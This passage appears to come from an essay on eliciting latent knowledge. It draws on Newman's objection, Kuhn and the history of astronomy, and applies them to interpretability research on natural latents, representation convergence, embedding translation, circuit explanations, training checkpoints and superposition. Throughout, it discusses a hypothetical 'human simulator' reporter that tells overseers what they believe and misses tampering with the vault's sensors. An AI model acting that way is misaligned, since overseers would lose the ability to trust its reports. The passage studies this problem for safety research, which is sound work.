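The mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's proposal that physics reveals only the structure of the world. A theory might claim only that there are four things and that some relation puts them in order. Any four objects, such as a spoon, a shoe, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, make this theory true. They can be listed in any order, and because a relation in logic is just a set of pairs, pairing each object with those after it on the list gives a relation that orders them. A claim about bare structure therefore tells us only how many things the world contains, as Russell conceded.

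Structural realists can reply that only real relations count, such as one thing causing another. But structure alone does not determine which relations are real, so that information must come from elsewhere.

The same objection applies to reading a neural network. Suppose a predictor's state has three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*, which stand for a diamond, a glass replica and a camera. A thief has replaced the diamond with the replica, so the state marks *b* and *c*, but not *a*, as in the vault. The overseers trust the footage and think the diamond is still there. One reporter uses the correct dictionary, and another uses a dictionary in which "the diamond" refers to *b* and "the replica" to *a*.

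| Sentence | Overseers' belief | Correct dictionary | Swapped dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | true | false | true |
| The replica is in the vault | false | true | false |
| The camera is in the vault | true | true | true |

The second reporter reads the predictor's state accurately and agrees with the overseers about everything. If the overseers had believed that all three objects were in the vault, the reporter could have changed the meaning of "in the vault" too. More generally, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. A network with enough distinct parts could therefore supply an interpretation that makes any consistent set of answers from the overseers true.

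Varied training would rule out a single swap, because when the diamond is in the vault and the replica is not, the swapped dictionary gives the wrong answer and the overseers can tell. But a reporter could choose a new dictionary each time by working out what the overseers believe and then finding an interpretation that makes it true. It would still be a human simulator, since its answers would match the overseers' beliefs. Requiring only that answers be true under some dictionary therefore excludes no bad reporters, but requiring the same dictionary in every case excludes many.

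### When a concept has to carry over

Answering Newman requires a reason why different learners would single out the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, derive one from probability theory. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them by different latent (unobserved) variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that the value of her latent can be calculated from the value of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. Alice could be an older theory or a human overseer, and Bob a newer theory or a predictor.

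The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so that once Λ is known, neither observation carries any information about the other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

It satisfies redundancy if each observation is enough to determine it, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

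A natural latent satisfies both. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas gives the temperature of the whole, and once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion do not help predict those in a distant portion.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. When the value of Bob's latent is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

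No condition weaker than redundancy gives the same guarantee. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem only partly answers Newman's objection, because Alice and Bob must already agree on what *X*₁ and *X*₂ are. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can find some shared way of dividing up what they observe. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists similarly have to group its microscopic states into cells, and different groupings give different entropies. A person and a predictor that receive the same footage could divide it in the same way, but the theorem would still require the predictor to have a latent that accounts for everything those parts have in common.

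### A coin with an unknown bias

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in both conditions. They measure the redundancy error by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about the latent that remain after seeing one observation. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and the redundancy error is at most ε_red, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

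In the worked example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. But no finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly, so the example uses a coarser quantity for redundancy, the median of the first batch, which shows whether it contained more heads or more tails. The second batch nearly always has the same majority. On average, seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch, compared with 1 bit before seeing any flips. Most of that remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

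With batches of three flips, mediation still holds exactly, but redundancy fails. Suppose the second batch is three tails. The probability that the first batch also had more tails than heads is 6/7, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty. If the second batch is two tails and a head, the probability is 22/35, which leaves 0.95 bits. The same figures apply with heads and tails exchanged. All four possible numbers of heads are equally likely, so the average is 0.77 bits. The theorem now limits the remaining uncertainty to 1.54 bits, which is uninformative because the quantity has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

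The theorem therefore covers concepts for which there is plentiful evidence in many places, such as temperature and probably the presence of a large solid object in a well-lit room. It does not cover a regularity that people have inferred from a handful of cases, even if that regularity is real.

### When the new theory predicts better

The premise that both agents make the same predictions fits scientific revolutions poorly, because scientists usually adopt a new theory partly for its better predictions. Einstein's theory explains a shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century that Newton's could not. The vault's predictor is likewise useful because it forecasts footage better than people can. The approximate version of the theorem relaxes mediation and redundancy but still requires agreement about observations. However, Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the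 two chosen parts of the world, so a Newtonian could leave out Mercury and rely on tides and falling stones.

A weaker premise is enough. The proof uses only Bob's probabilities, and it requires only that Bob predict that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) will match. Bob may disagree with Alice about everything else. For example, even if a new theory of heat predicts different temperatures from the old one, the old concept of temperature can be translated into the new theory as long as the new theory predicts that two thermometers in the same bath will agree.

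Tampering violates even this weaker premise. Suppose people judge whether the diamond is in the vault either by the camera or by a scale under the pedestal. The two ordinarily agree, but if a plan falsifies the picture, the predictor will expect them to disagree. Rare disagreements barely raise the average error. If the camera and the scale disagree in one case in a thousand, the redundancy error is at most about 0.011 bits, a fifth of the error in Carol's example. The theorem then guarantees an almost perfect translation on average, but the translation could be wrong in every case of tampering.

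The theorem also limits how much information a translation can lose, but not how much computation it takes. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's might take millions of steps to compute, and ARC's penalty on complicated reporters would then favour the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard.

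### Whether models converge

If some concepts fit the world better than others, models trained separately should arrive at similar ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, even when one learns from images and another from text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models.

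In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Networks with more neurons per layer can look alike by chance when there are few pictures. Networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best match, this gives more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that compares whole sets of representations at once. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation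 stayed near 0.85. Better models agreed more about which things are close together, but not about how far apart they are.

The agreement about neighbours may also be fairly crude. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, gave the models many more pictures and captions to choose from. The models' lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 13.5 per cent with 1,024 candidates, but by 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car as a car's nearest neighbour. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

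*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply to both studies, argues that the loss of global similarity may come from the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers, so global convergence remains an open question. It also attributes at least part of the fall in overlap to keeping the number of neighbours at ten, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger collection. This second point is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' own finding that the overlap stayed steady when the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They regard the fixed-length list as a test of finer and finer detail.

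Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from their common design. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the type of network predicted similarity better than the developer or the source of the training data did, though only by one of two measures. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data.

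People produced most of the data. They took the photographs, wrote the captions, and chose human-sized things they found worth recording. A vision model and a language model could agree about cars because both learned from people who care about cars. Satellite images or medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments and decided where to point them. This agreement is useful for ELK while it lasts, since a model that has inherited human categories is easier to interpret. It gives less reason to expect familiar concepts in a predictor that learned from raw sensor readings or its own experiments.

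For the vault, the worrying results on fine detail also matter more than the reassuring overlap in broad categories. Nearly any model of the vault will represent a bright stone on a pedestal, but the overseers need to distinguish a diamond from a good copy, and that difference lies within a broad category.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

The strongest evidence that structure alone can identify concepts comes from text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of a passage. Two models give the same passage different numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a system that learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same passage embedded by both models. In most experiments, they trained it on a million embeddings from each model, made from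 different sets of passages.

Vec2vec maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. Four requirements guide its training:

- Translated embeddings must look genuine to a second network, which learns at the same time to detect translations.
- An embedding mapped into the shared space and straight back must come out nearly unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back again must also return to nearly the same numbers.
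- Passages that were close together before translation must still be close together afterwards.

None of these requirements refers to what a passage means. They work because the embeddings, like the unlabelled railway map, form an irregular pattern that fits another model's pattern in very few ways. An arbitrary permutation of the kind Newman described would scramble the distances between embeddings.

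Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking which of 8,192 embeddings in the target model was closest to it. When they translated from IBM's Granite model to GTR, an older model of a different design, the closest embedding was the right one 99 per cent of the time. Without translation, this pair's embeddings almost never matched. The results for some other pairs are less impressive than they look, because those models shared an underlying design and their embeddings matched perfectly without translation.

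The method was much less reliable on material unlike the questions and Wikipedia passages the translators were trained on. On medical records, the success rate from Granite to GTR fell to 60 per cent, and the rate from GTR to a third model, E5, was 1 per cent. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded between 0 and 72 per cent of the time, depending on the other model. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair of models, removing either the round-trip requirement or the distance requirement reduced the success rate from 91 per cent to zero.

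These matches are between two models. A match between a model and a person is harder to obtain, because people can't supply a million embeddings of their own thoughts. The closest equivalent is their judgments of which objects belong together, which cover only objects they already know. A predictor's states could instead be translated into those of a language model, which would then put them into words. This is Davidson's case of the Saturnians who translate Plutonian, and the overseers would have to trust the language model. The two models would also need to represent much the same subject matter. In Jha and colleagues' main tests, both models were trained on English prose, whereas the vault's predictor was trained on a camera feed. The weak results with CLIP suggest that such a difference matters.

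### Many explanations of one network

Even for a single network, several incompatible accounts of how it works can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it should have been easy to tell which method it used.

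Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, parts of the network that could each compute XOR without the rest. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test each match causally, they ran the network on one input, copied the activations of the chosen neurons into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

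The problem grew with the size of the network. When the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who claims this would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

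Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the copying test. Researchers often apply a function to the activations before deciding what to copy, because a concept may be spread over many neurons. The test requires only that this function be reversible. Sutter and colleagues show that without further restrictions, any algorithm that solves a task will pass the test on any network that solves it. Their proof makes some assumptions about the network, chiefly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. Given all that information, a complicated enough function can carry out the algorithm's steps itself, whatever the network does. Newman's objection therefore applies here too, and causal tests alone do not answer it.

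The same thing happened in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible function, the algorithm passed perfectly even on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With a linear function, which can only form weighted sums of activations, it came close to passing only on the largest model after full training.

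### Constraints that narrow the choice

Restricting the causal test to linear functions therefore restores some of its value as evidence. But there is good evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear test would miss those. A sufficiently flexible test would find any concept the researcher proposed, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between. Repeating each analysis on an untrained copy of the network is a partial safeguard. If the explanation fits the untrained copy equally well, its fit to the trained network is not evidence that the network learned the proposed concepts.

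Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that needing one more neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. In ELK, this preference could also favour the human simulator.

Training a network on several logic gates at once was more effective. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, after which there was no clear change. The number probably fell because the network had less spare capacity. A dictionary for the vault's predictor would be similarly constrained if it had to give correct answers about the diamond, the doors and the scale in thousands of situations.

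Causal tests are most informative when some words already have a fixed reference. In the swapped-dictionary example, the overseers could alter part *a* of the predictor's state so that it registers the object as back on the pedestal, and then check the predictor's forecast for an instrument that distinguishes diamond from glass. If the forecast changes from "glass" to "diamond", then *a* stands for the diamond. The swapped dictionary fails this test. The overseers would need to know which of the predictor's outputs is the forecast for that instrument, and they would need an instrument whose readings the plan has not falsified.

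The overseers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can calculate an orbit without choosing between them. Similarly, if every interpretation of the predictor that passes the tests implies that the diamond is gone, the overseers don't need to know which interpretation is right. If some imply that it is still there, the overseers know that their tests have not settled the question and that they should not yet rely on the reporter's answer.

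## Intermediate steps, time and the historical record

Sixteenth-century astronomers also lacked a conclusive observational test of whether the Earth moved. Astronomers did not detect the most direct sign of its motion, a yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars, until the 1830s. They could still calculate where the planets would appear in the meantime, because the new astronomy came in stages and each stage left most of the older vocabulary usable.

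### From Copernicus to Newton

Copernicus published his book in 1543, and Newton published the *Principia* 144 years later, in 1687. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre, but he followed the plan of Ptolemy's treatise and still modelled the planets' motions with circles upon circles. Anyone trained on Ptolemy could therefore use Copernicus's book. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published tables of planetary positions based on Copernicus's models, and even astronomers who were sure the Earth stood still used them.

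In 1588 Tycho Brahe proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Seen from the Earth, the planets lie in the same directions as in Copernicus's system. Mizrahi says in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that if the Copernican system had a competitor, it was Tycho's system and not Ptolemy's, which makes the change look much less like a revolution.

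Johannes Kepler went further in his 1609 book on Mars. He began by working through the same problems in Ptolemy's, Copernicus's and Tycho's systems side by side, so that a reader who favoured any of them could follow. He then reported that his best model with a circular orbit missed some of Tycho's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler trusted these observations too much to ignore the error. He described several failed attempts to remove it before he arrived at the ellipse, so readers can still see what each change was meant to fix.

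Even Newton stated Kepler's rule relating a planet's period to its distance from the Sun in a form that held whether the Earth went round the Sun or the Sun round the Earth. He still called Jupiter's moons planets, though he distinguished them from the "primary" planets. The word had a wider sense before it narrowed to the modern one.

The two ends of a chain can be far apart even if each step is short. Aberdein (2018), in *Redefining Revolutions*, compares such a chain to a row of colours from red to blue, in which each colour looks much like its neighbours. He distinguishes changes that give every key part of the old theory a counterpart in the new one from changes that permanently lose some parts, and notes that a series of changes of the first kind can add up to a large break. Astronomers managed because somebody at each step understood both the old theory and the new one. A person who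 first studies a predictor after its training has only the end result and none of the intermediate steps.

### How quickly scientists change their minds

Some of the 144 years may have been needed for opponents of the new ideas to die. Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Kuhn quoted the remark in *Structure*. If Planck was right, the historical record gives little reason for optimism about ELK, since a model can finish training long before a new generation of overseers grows up.

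Tests have given his principle little support as an account of revolutions. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues found that age was a minor factor in how British scientists received evolution in the years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In 1988 Peter Messeri found that older geologists had adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

The best measurements concern ordinary research rather than revolutions. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied small fields of the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died while still active, comparing each field with similar ones whose leading scientist had survived. The number of papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and within five years this increase had offset the collaborators' decline.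 These additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. This is evidence about who chooses to work on a subject, not about how long an outsider needs to understand it, since an outsider could have understood the star's ideas and still judged a challenge unwise. The researchers also caution against applying their results to sciences with a different social structure.

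A person studying a predictor faces no such deterrent, so the social part of the historical delay would probably not recur. Discovery accounted for much of the remaining delay. Tycho spent decades observing, and Newton had to develop much of the mathematics he needed. Overseers would not have to repeat that work if the predictor had already done the equivalent, but they would still have to understand the result.

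### Knowledge that may be cheaper to train than to explain

Christiano and colleagues doubt that human understanding could keep up even with a great deal of help. They imagine AI assistants that automate science, meaning all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They generously assume that the assistants are safe and report their results honestly. The assistants would teach people what the vault's AI knows, so that people could label cases they could not label before.

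The difficulty is that ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without safeguards. The adjustments gradient descent makes need not correspond to how people revise their beliefs, so either process could take less computation to acquire a given piece of knowledge. Where gradient descent takes much less, the available computation will run out before the assistants have taught people everything the predictor has learned.

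ARC's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape a protein folds into. Christiano and colleagues think that training a model that can explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does could well cost significantly more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. Biologists might then come to rely on networks while understanding nothing about them except that their predictions were good.

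In the vault example, the bad reporter would now reason as well as possible within the best set of concepts that people had the resources to learn. It would answer every training question correctly, but it would miss tampering that exploited, say, a property of transistors that the assistants never had the resources to teach.

ARC presents all this as plausible and offers no measurements. That is enough for ARC's purposes, because it rejects any method for which it can describe a believable failure, but it is not enough for a forecast. The AlphaFold example also makes gradient descent look better than it should, because comparing only the computing used leaves out the half century of laboratory work that determined the roughly 170,000 protein structures the system learned from.

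Discovering a theory is also harder than understanding one that already exists. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us their code, along with a program that turns it into video of our lives. Working out the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar things might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. Physics teaching partly supports this hope, since students learn in a few years what took 144 years to work out, but their teachers already understand the theory and can correct them. ARC is not satisfied with this hope and wants to be able to say how people would know they had found the right match.

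### Following a concept through training

A machine's foreign ontology develops gradually, as scientific concepts did, and seems to appear all at once only to someone who first examines the network after training. Gradient descent proceeds in many small steps, and developers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. For each of its Pythia language models, the research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints from 143,000 steps of training.

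Some alignment researchers have proposed using this record to interpret a predictor while it is still learning. They would try to identify each internal term when it first appears, then follow it from checkpoint to checkpoint. The proposal borrows from the causal theory of reference. Astronomers named Neptune in 1846, and later speakers have used the word for the same planet because they learned it through a chain of speakers going back to that naming. Similarly, if a finished network's structure fits several interpretations, its history could help researchers choose between them.

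Developers could arrange the training data to make it easier to catch a concept when it first appears in the network. For example, if they know that pictures of cats come next, they can look for a cat detector then. Human experts would interpret parts of the network at successive stages, and a reporter with access to the earlier states, the earlier interpretations and the training data would learn from their answers. The network should be easiest to interpret early in training, while it is still simple. But the reporter would also learn any mistake that the experts made consistently, and a wrong label at an early stage could lead to errors at every later stage.

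The method needs features that last long enough to follow, and some do. In 2025 two groups tracked features through the training of language models with crosscoders, variants of the sparse autoencoder that identify features shared by several checkpoints. Xuyang Ge and colleagues found that most features began to form around one point in training, and that more complex ones appeared later. Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut detected some features that emerged during training, some that persisted and some that the model stopped using.

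Small losses would also add up. If 1 per cent of the remaining original features disappeared in each of the 153 intervals between Pythia's checkpoints, only about 21 per cent would be left at the end. Yet neighbouring checkpoints would differ very little, like neighbouring colours in Aberdein's row.

Some changes look abrupt from outside. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. It soon memorized the sums in its training data but got most new sums wrong for thousands more rounds of training. Then its accuracy on new sums quickly rose to nearly perfect. The researchers worked out that the finished network treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Once they knew this, they could measure the method at earlier checkpoints. They found that it had been growing long before the accuracy jumped, and that the jump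 came as the memorized answers faded.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find intermediate steps behind a sudden change, but the researchers knew what to look for only because they already understood the finished network. Historians have the same advantage when they trace "planet" back from its modern meaning. Overseers watching a predictor develop a concept that people lack would not know in advance what the finished concept would be.

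Checkpoints also don't include reasons for the changes between them. Kepler wrote down which error troubled him, what he tried and what he wanted to keep. Gradient descent makes every change for the same reason, to reduce the error on some batch of data. If a predictor's category for clear stones splits in two during training, there is no written explanation of which half should keep the old name.

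Developers can make up for some of this by experiment. They can restart training from a checkpoint with different data and see whether the category still splits. Historians can't run a similar test of whether Kepler would have reached his 1609 results without Tycho's observations. Such experiments can show what caused a change, but they can't recover a decision about how people should use the old word, because nobody made one.

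### Deciding how an old word applies

Scientists have often had to make decisions of this kind. When astronomers found that Pluto was one of many icy bodies beyond Neptune, no measurement could settle whether to go on calling it a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded it. By contrast, people still use the word "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, although Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that they are different minerals.

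Suppose a vault in 1763 held a piece of jadeite, and a plan would chemically turn it into nephrite. If the owner asked afterward whether the jade was still there, "yes" would be correct in the English of the time, although the owner might later have cared about the difference. A more careful reporter would add that its answer ignores a distinction the owner does not make. As the predictor's knowledge grew, the reporter would have to add this warning to more and more answers, and overseers would mainly learn how much they did not know.

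Some researchers argue that nobody could automate such decisions without information about human values. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event might divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed before a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. Whether this pilot belongs with the licensed ones depends on the purpose of the distinction, which might be to satisfy the law or to prevent accidents.

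The general argument starts from a training method with two guarantees. The reporters this method produces never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and after training on a set of cases that people can label, each reporter correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the set. Developers could add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor and reporter, and repeat. If they could always find a predictor that computed something useful for the next round, they could continue until they had covered every case. Eventually they would reach cases in which people would have to revise their concepts, and the right revision depends on what people want. Yet all the labels came from plain factual questions, so it is a mystery where the information about what people want came from.

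Turning a diamond or a dog to face the other way harms neither. Replacing every molecule with its mirror image would not harm the diamond either, but the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. Geometry alone does not explain why the replacement harms only the dog. A reporter that refused to call the mirrored dog "healthy" would need to know what people want from a living animal.

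The general argument faces good objections. The process could continue forever with little progress. For example, a document classifier might improve in each round only by handling one more blank space at the end of a document. Repeated inference from the same labels also adds no information beyond what the labels and the method's assumptions already contain. If developers consider only cases with a clear answer, as ARC does, the revisions need never arise. The researchers who made the argument looked for a formal contradiction and did not find one.

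In borderline cases, the facts don't determine how a word applies, so somebody has to decide. A reporter could answer "unclear" in those cases, and the vault's AI could choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. But people who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was a clear case. Developers therefore can't find all the borderline cases by asking people which ones seem unclear.

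### What past cases can predict

Every argument from the history of science to machines generalizes from cases, and philosophers disagree about whether Kuhn's cases can support such generalizations. Mizrahi grants for the sake of argument that Newton's and Einstein's theories are incommensurable, but argues that a few selected episodes give weak inductive support to any general claim about scientific change, because someone else could select different ones.

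Mizrahi's own example is the circulation of the blood. The ancient physician Galen taught that blood passes from one side of the heart to the other through pores in the wall between them. In the sixteenth century, Andreas Vesalius could find no such pores, and Realdus Columbus described a route through the lungs instead. William Harvey argued that blood circulates around the whole body, but he never saw the connections between arteries and veins that Galen's theory had also required. Marcello Malpighi found them with a microscope after Harvey's death, so an old concept became part of the new theory. Mizrahi claims only that this case counts against the generalization about incommensurability, not that it refutes Kuhn. He adds that if incommensurability affects just some changes of theory, it cannot help predict the next one.

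Kindi defends Kuhn in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model* by denying that he proposed an empirical hypothesis that needs support from historical cases. In *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?* (2015), Marcum replies that argument is not the only support the thesis has, and possibly not the most persuasive. According to Mizrahi's *Reply to James Marcum* (2015), Marcum appeals to the historian's personal experience. These replies may protect Kuhn's philosophy, but they make it less useful for forecasting, because if his model was never an empirical generalization, nobody can extend it to neural networks as one.

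Patton's defence is more useful because it proposes a mechanism. In *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories* (2015), Patton argues that incommensurability arises because scientists must solve problems by the rules of their paradigm, and those rules change. Her chapter in Mizrahi's edited collection *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018) traces the rules to scientific training. She imagines a researcher who has learned that electricity is a fluid and that a battery is a jar of liquid. Shown a stack of dry cells, the researcher reports that there are no batteries in the room. This mechanism probably does not operate in networks, because although they also acquire habits from training, they do not learn them from textbooks or from teachers who share a view of what counts as a solution.

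Patton also points out that Kuhn needed to assume that no single paradigm gives access to all phenomena. She does not think the work he drew on provides enough evidence for this. Without that assumption, incommensurability might be a temporary inconvenience on the way to a more powerful framework. A predictor that performed well in every field would not settle whether the assumption is true, because Patton's test is whether scientists could use such a framework to do research.

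Pessimists can point out that new theories sometimes lose answers that older ones supplied. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, uses the term "Kuhn-loss" for the standard beliefs that scientists discard when they change paradigms, while Aberdein uses it for a loss of explanatory power. Descartes, for example, held that a whirlpool of matter carries the planets around the Sun, which explained why they all orbit in the same direction. Newton's law of gravity allows either direction, so his followers lost that explanation. Astronomers later found another in the theory that the planets formed from a rotating disc.

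Newton's followers had lost only the explanation and could still say which way each planet moved. ARC's blunt questions are about facts of that sort. Kuhn-loss is therefore a weak reason to expect a predictor to lose track of the diamond, and a better reason to expect that some human questions about why things happen will have no good answer in the predictor's terms.

The historical evidence for optimism about translation has a selection effect. Historians can describe an old theory only after they have made sense of it, and readers tend to dismiss a text that nobody can follow as confused or fraudulent, so failures of translation are easy to overlook. Ancient scripts allow a fairer count because museums display the undeciphered ones too, while no comparable collection exists for theories that nobody has understood. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, but Linear A, which came from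 the same excavations on Crete, was still undeciphered at the end of the century.

Kuhn's choice of cases has the opposite bias, since he was looking for breaks. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel out. The proportion of historical gaps that scientists crossed is therefore not an estimate of the chance of crossing the next one. A single success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever understand a radically different ontology. But every theory in the record, whether or not anyone can still read it, was once understood by some group of people.

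## Representations that are distributed and very numerous

On Kuhn's later view, scientists who wanted to understand a rival theory had to learn only a small cluster of terms, such as "phlogiston" and the terms related to it. A list of the features in one layer of a neural network can be far longer. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic listed 34 million candidate features for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized language model.

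The two figures measure different things. Kuhn's cluster contains only the terms that changed, while the 34 million include every feature the researchers' method found in the layer, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has counted how many of these features lack a human counterpart. But a reporter would have to find the relevant ones among all the others, and historians of chemistry never had to search through so many.

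### How features share dimensions

A layer's activations are a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Distributing concepts this way does not by itself let a network store more of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two features' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

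In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this as the reason single neurons often respond to unrelated things. At most *d* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *d* dimensions, so if a layer stores more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of others. The network can tolerate this interference if each feature is absent from most inputs.

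In the simplest case, two features share one number. Suppose a network adds 1 to the number when a passage mentions diamonds and subtracts 1 when it mentions walruses. Later layers can treat a positive value as diamonds and a negative one as walruses. This fails only when a passage mentions both, because the sum is then 0, the same as when it mentions neither. If each topic independently appears in 1 per cent of passages, this happens once in 10,000 passages. A network that reserved the number for diamonds would fail to represent walruses in one passage out of 100.

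Such errors occur in unusual combinations, which a tampering plan may well produce. In the example, neither a reporter nor the later layers could recover the diamond from the 0, so that number contains no knowledge to elicit.

### How many directions fit

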